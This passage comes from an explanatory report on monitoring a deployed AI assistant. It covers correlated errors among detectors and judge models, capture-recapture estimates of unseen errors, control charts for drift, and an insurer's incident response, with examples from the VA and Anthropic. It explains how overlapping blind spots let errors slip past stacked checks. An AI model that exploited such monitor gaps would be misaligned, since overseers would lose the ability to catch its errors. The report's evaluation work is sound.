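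The handlers' edits are an unreliable substitute for the audit, because handlers also edit for style and miss some errors. If the share of edited drafts falls from 30% to 10%, the assistant may have improved or the handlers may have stopped reading closely. To find out which, the insurer has to draw a random sample of the drafts that handlers approved without changes and have someone else check them against the claim files.

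## Do the checks together catch what each one misses?

An insurer that doubts one detector can add another. If each misses 10% of bad outputs, and their misses are independent, only 10% × 10% = 1% of bad outputs get past both. That is 20 of the assistant's 2,000 bad outputs a month.

Independence is a strong assumption. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. For miss rates p₁ and p₂, and a correlation ρ between the misses,

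share that both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

With two miss rates of 10% and a correlation of 0.5, this gives 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5%.

| Correlation | Errors that both detectors miss | Bad outputs past both each month |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 20 |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 65 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 110 |
| 1 | 10% | 200 |

Adding more detectors may not help much. Suppose 5.3% of errors are undetectable by any detector, and each detector randomly misses 5% of the rest. Each then misses 10% overall, and the misses of any two have a correlation of 0.5. Adding a third detector to the first two cuts the monthly misses only from 110 to about 105, and adding more cannot reduce them further.

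Each new detector also adds false alarms. If two detectors each have a 10% false-positive rate and their false alarms are independent, the second wrongly flags another 8,820 good outputs a month. At a correlation of 0.5, the second detector catches 90 more errors, so staff would read about 99 additional flags for each additional error.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the one third expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. Some of this agreement may come from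 tempting wrong options or mistakes in the answer key.

Shared errors also distort grading. A judge model that would give the same wrong answer as the assistant will mark that answer correct. In the same study, judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from their own company.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, which is the judgement a grounding check makes. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

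9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong. The panel's majority vote scored 72.0%, barely above the 71.8% of its best single member. Judges may do better on plain questions about an excess, because the sentences in this test were hard and the "correct" answer was the majority view of 100 people who often disagreed.

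Choosing a judge from another company helps only slightly, if at all. Gorbett and colleagues trained probes on the activations of 15 open-weight models. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their probes from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Across individual pairs, the share ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a deployer gains more by picking accurate checkers than by picking unrelated ones.

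*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) found a larger benefit. Song planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and scripts written by Claude. Two reviews by the same model caught 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by another company's model caught 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not significantly beat two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come from adding a better reviewer rather than from combining different models.

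Some evidence points the other way. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 and found that their errors overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. These figures are hard to interpret without the judges' error rates. If overlap means the share of two judges' combined errors that both made, independent judges that are each wrong 30% of the time would overlap by about 18%. If each judge were wrong 10% of the time, the same overlap would imply a correlation of 0.2 to 0.3 between their errors.

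Judges may also favour text like their own, though earlier studies probably exaggerated this. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, took questions that a judge had answered badly and replaced its answer with an equally bad one from another model. The judge often preferred that answer too, which suggests it couldn't tell good answers from bad ones on those questions. This uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and only about half of the earlier results remained statistically significant.

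Checks can miss the same error even when no two of them use the same model. The grounding check, the comparison of repeated answers and a reviewer who reads only the fetched passage would all miss the $250 excess from last year's policy. Comparing policy dates would catch the error because, like the citation checker's database search, it uses evidence that the other checks don't use.

A judge without the necessary evidence can make the service worse. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports that automatically revising outputs on the advice of an imprecise judge can produce worse results than leaving them unchanged.

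### How to estimate what every check missed

The insurer can plant errors and send them through the whole series of checks. If 3 of 100 planted errors get past every check, the estimated miss rate is 3%, with a 95% interval of about 0.6% to 8.5%. With 2,000 real errors a month, the checks would miss about 12 to 170 of them.

Planted errors may be easier to catch than real ones. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) argues that a checker can catch random errors very well and still miss the ones its own model tends to make, so the test has to use that model's real mistakes. The insurer can collect these from complaints and successful appeals, but they won't include errors that nobody noticed.

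Capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to count animals, needs no planted errors. Suppose a detector finds 150 errors among the month's 10,000 claim recommendations, and claims handlers who have not seen its flags find 120. Staff confirm all of them, and 90 are on both lists. The detector found 90 of the handlers' 120 errors, or 75%. If it also found 75% of all errors, the total is

150 × 120 / 90 = 200

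The two lists contain 150 + 120 − 90 = 180 different errors, so about 20 of the estimated 200 remain unseen. *Hepatitis A surveillance* sets out a version of this method that epidemiologists use. It gives a 95% interval of about 187 to 213 total errors, or 7 to 33 unseen.

That interval assumes the two lists are independent. Suppose the recommendations contain another 100 errors, all omitted exclusions that neither the detector nor the handlers notice. Both lists would be the same and the estimate would still be 200, but 120 errors would be unseen instead of 20.

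A weaker correlation between the misses would also matter. If the true total were 250 errors, the correlation would be about 0.3, within the range researchers have measured between language models, and the insurer would have 70 unseen errors. Letting handlers see the detector's flags first would make the problem worse, because the lists would overlap more and the estimate would fall.

Software engineers have met this problem when inspecting documents for defects. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that with fewer than four inspectors, no version of the method was accurate enough and the estimates were substantially too low. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three sources, so that analysts can assess whether the sources depend on one another. The insurer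 could add customer complaints as a third source, but should still treat the estimate as a minimum.

Gorbett and colleagues offer another minimum that can be calculated without labels. The insurer asks two judges about the statements "the excess is above $400" and "the excess is $400 or less". One must be false, so if both judges accept both statements, they share an error. In tests of the models' written verdicts, such contradictions revealed 30% to 78% of the shared errors, depending on the models and data. In the remaining shared errors, at least one judge accepted the false statement and rejected the true one, which looks the same as a correct verdict without labels.

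### How to notice drift

All of these estimates go out of date. Suppose customers start asking longer questions after a storm, and the typical answer grows from ten statements to twenty. A grounding check that wrongly fails 2% of good statements will then flag 33% of good answers instead of 18%. New policy wording or a new model version can also change a detector's error rates.

To detect such changes, the insurer can run a fixed test set of questions with known answers every night. Because the questions stay the same, a drop in the score should come from the system or its grading.

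It can also plot live results on a control chart, which has limits that chance alone rarely crosses. For a normal rate p and n outputs a day, the usual limits are

p ± 3 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

The insurer's detector normally flags 11.6% of about 3,300 outputs a day, so the chart's limits are roughly 9.9% and 13.3%. The daily flag rate would cross them by chance about once a year. If the share of bad outputs doubled from 2% to 4%, the average flag rate would rise to 13.2%. This is just inside the upper limit, so the chart would raise an alarm on a little under half of days.

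If the detector's recall fell from 90% to 45%, the flag rate would drop to 10.7% and stay within the limits on more than nine days in ten.

| Change | Fixed test set | Control chart of live flags |
|---|---|---|
| The provider updates the model | Detects errors on the tested questions | Detects it only if the flag rate moves |
| Customers ask about a new subject | Misses it | May detect it |
| The insurer replaces a policy | Detects outdated answers if staff have updated the answer key | Misses answers that match the old policy |
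| Quality falls slowly | Detects it if staff compare scores with the original ones | Misses it if staff keep recalculating the limits |
| A fault affects a few users | Misses it unless the test follows the same route | Usually misses it in the average |

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three infrastructure bugs that intermittently degraded Claude's answers in August and early September 2025. Users complained in early August, but the company could not at first distinguish their reports from normal variation. According to a passage quoted by Willison (2025), the company's evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and privacy controls limited engineers' access to conversations.

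Something similar happened in spring 2026, when Anthropic changed the software and instructions around its models. Each change affected different users at different times, and neither internal use nor evaluations initially reproduced the faults. An instruction to shorten answers, added on 16 April, made the models' code worse, and the company withdrew it four days later.

Monitoring inputs can give an earlier warning, but it doesn't show whether a change in them matters. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a model that the Israeli health provider Clalit used to predict which patients would need hospital care. In mid-2023, Clalit's monitoring detected a shift in the recorded values of one blood test. According to the paper, the shift could have affected the predictions if the model had relied more on that test.

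### What happens after an alert

Suppose the insurer had discovered the $250 error on 10 March instead of in October. The nightly test includes 20 questions about excesses, and the assistant gets 14 wrong, which triggers an alert. An employee first triages the alert, which means deciding whether it is real and how urgent it is. The employee confirms the correct figures in the current policy and repeats some of the questions. Customers may rely on these answers, so the employee has the assistant pass all questions about excesses to staff for now.

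The log shows that every wrong answer used a passage from last year's policy and the errors began after a manager approved configuration 14 on 1 March. The insurer compares configurations 13 and 14 and finds that someone removed a filter that excluded expired policies. It can restore configuration 13 immediately, before it has found every affected customer.

Staff then search the log for all answers since 1 March that used an expired passage. Searching for "$250" instead would miss errors about other clauses and include customers whose excess really is $250. Suppose the search finds 1,200 answers, and staff determine that 300 gave customers wrong information. The insurer writes to those customers with the right information, reopens any claim decisions that relied on the old passages, and decides whether to honour the lower excess. It records each correction in the audit trail.

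Finally, engineers repair configuration 14 and add a test that compares policy dates. The test should fail on the faulty version and pass on the repaired one, since a test that passes on both would not have caught the error.

Restoring the old version works here because the insurer controls the filter. If the provider's model update had caused the errors, the old model might no longer be available, and the insurer might have to keep sending these questions to staff.

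### Where the process breaks down

The process depends on somebody reading the alerts. With 9,800 false alarms a month, staff may start dismissing flags without looking, a problem known as alert fatigue. Asking customers to report errors adds another burden. An attendee at the NIST workshops told Rao and colleagues that people are likely to ignore pop-up surveys, or answer them only when unhappy.

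Responsibility for the checks is often unclear as well. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) proposes that developers track drift and stability while the organisations using a product check its safety in their own work, but warns that each may lack the other's data. Attendees at the NIST workshops asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" In the insurer's case, the provider knows when it changed the model, and the insurer knows which customers received wrong answers.

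*Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), by the inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, describes most of these problems in one health service. Clinical staff used two general chat tools to draft notes and summarise care. Two teams coordinated AI work without a formal governance relationship, and their leaders did not coordinate with the patient safety centre before making the tools available.

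The VA had no way to identify notes written with AI. Inspectors searched a patient safety system that receives about 180,000 reports a year and found no mention of AI. This is very weak evidence of safety, because the system had no category for AI, and a safety manager might file an incident under its effect on the patient. The inspectors cite a study that found a hallucination rate of 1.5% in AI-written clinical notes, and 44% of those hallucinations could have affected diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected.

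Many organisations also lack labelled outcomes, so they use whatever feedback they have. *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (2026) describes a hospital system that learned from sparse user feedback to predict which answers users would reject, with an AUROC of 0.719. But a user may reject a correct answer or accept a plausible false one. Pooling results may help when errors are sparse. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) proposes monitoring a shared capability, such as summarising, across all the applications that use it.

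### Does monitoring reduce harm?

The best before-and-after figures come from a company's study of its own product, *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026). The product, Hyperscribe, turns recorded medical visits into entries in patients' charts. Error reports fell from 79% of user feedback in September to 30% in December, while positive comments rose from 14% to 45%. Engineers had used the feedback to fix specific faults, such as Hyperscribe attributing a relative's illness to the patient.

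These are shares of 107 comments, not error rates, and the study had no comparison group. Users who had already reported a fault may have stopped commenting. In separate tests on 823 cases, the median score stayed at 83% to 84% through three rounds of changes to prompts and structure. It rose to about 95% when the company adopted newer underlying models. Any customer of those models might have seen that improvement without monitoring.

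The tests were still useful because they showed that sending simpler steps to smaller models cut costs by an estimated 20% to 30% without lowering the score. But they required clinicians to spend 919 hours writing and checking the scoring rules.

Sceptics can point to organisations that base monitoring on how a tool is classified rather than on the risk it poses. The VA required safeguards, including continuous monitoring, for a tool that drafts notes from recorded visits, but not for the chat tools that staff used for similar work, because it had not classified the chat tools as "high-impact". An attendee at the NIST workshops asked how anyone can trust internal compliance monitoring "when there are many compliance failures". The same doubt applies to New York City's bias-audit law, since state auditors found 17 potential violations where the city had found one.

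Outside scrutiny prompted some action at the VA. After the inspectors' first warning in January 2026, it added patient safety staff to an AI committee and planned a reporting category for AI. It aims to complete the wider changes by April 2027. The inspectors have not yet shown that fewer patients are harmed.

*Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of research on medical AI in use, concludes that direct evidence on live monitoring is still limited. Monitoring can clearly find faults, and Anthropic's withdrawal of its instruction shows that a company can act on them within days. The evidence that monitoring reduces harm overall is much weaker. An insurer could test whether its alert process does so by introducing it in randomly chosen claims teams first. Reviewers who don't know which teams use it would then count the wrongful refusals in each team.
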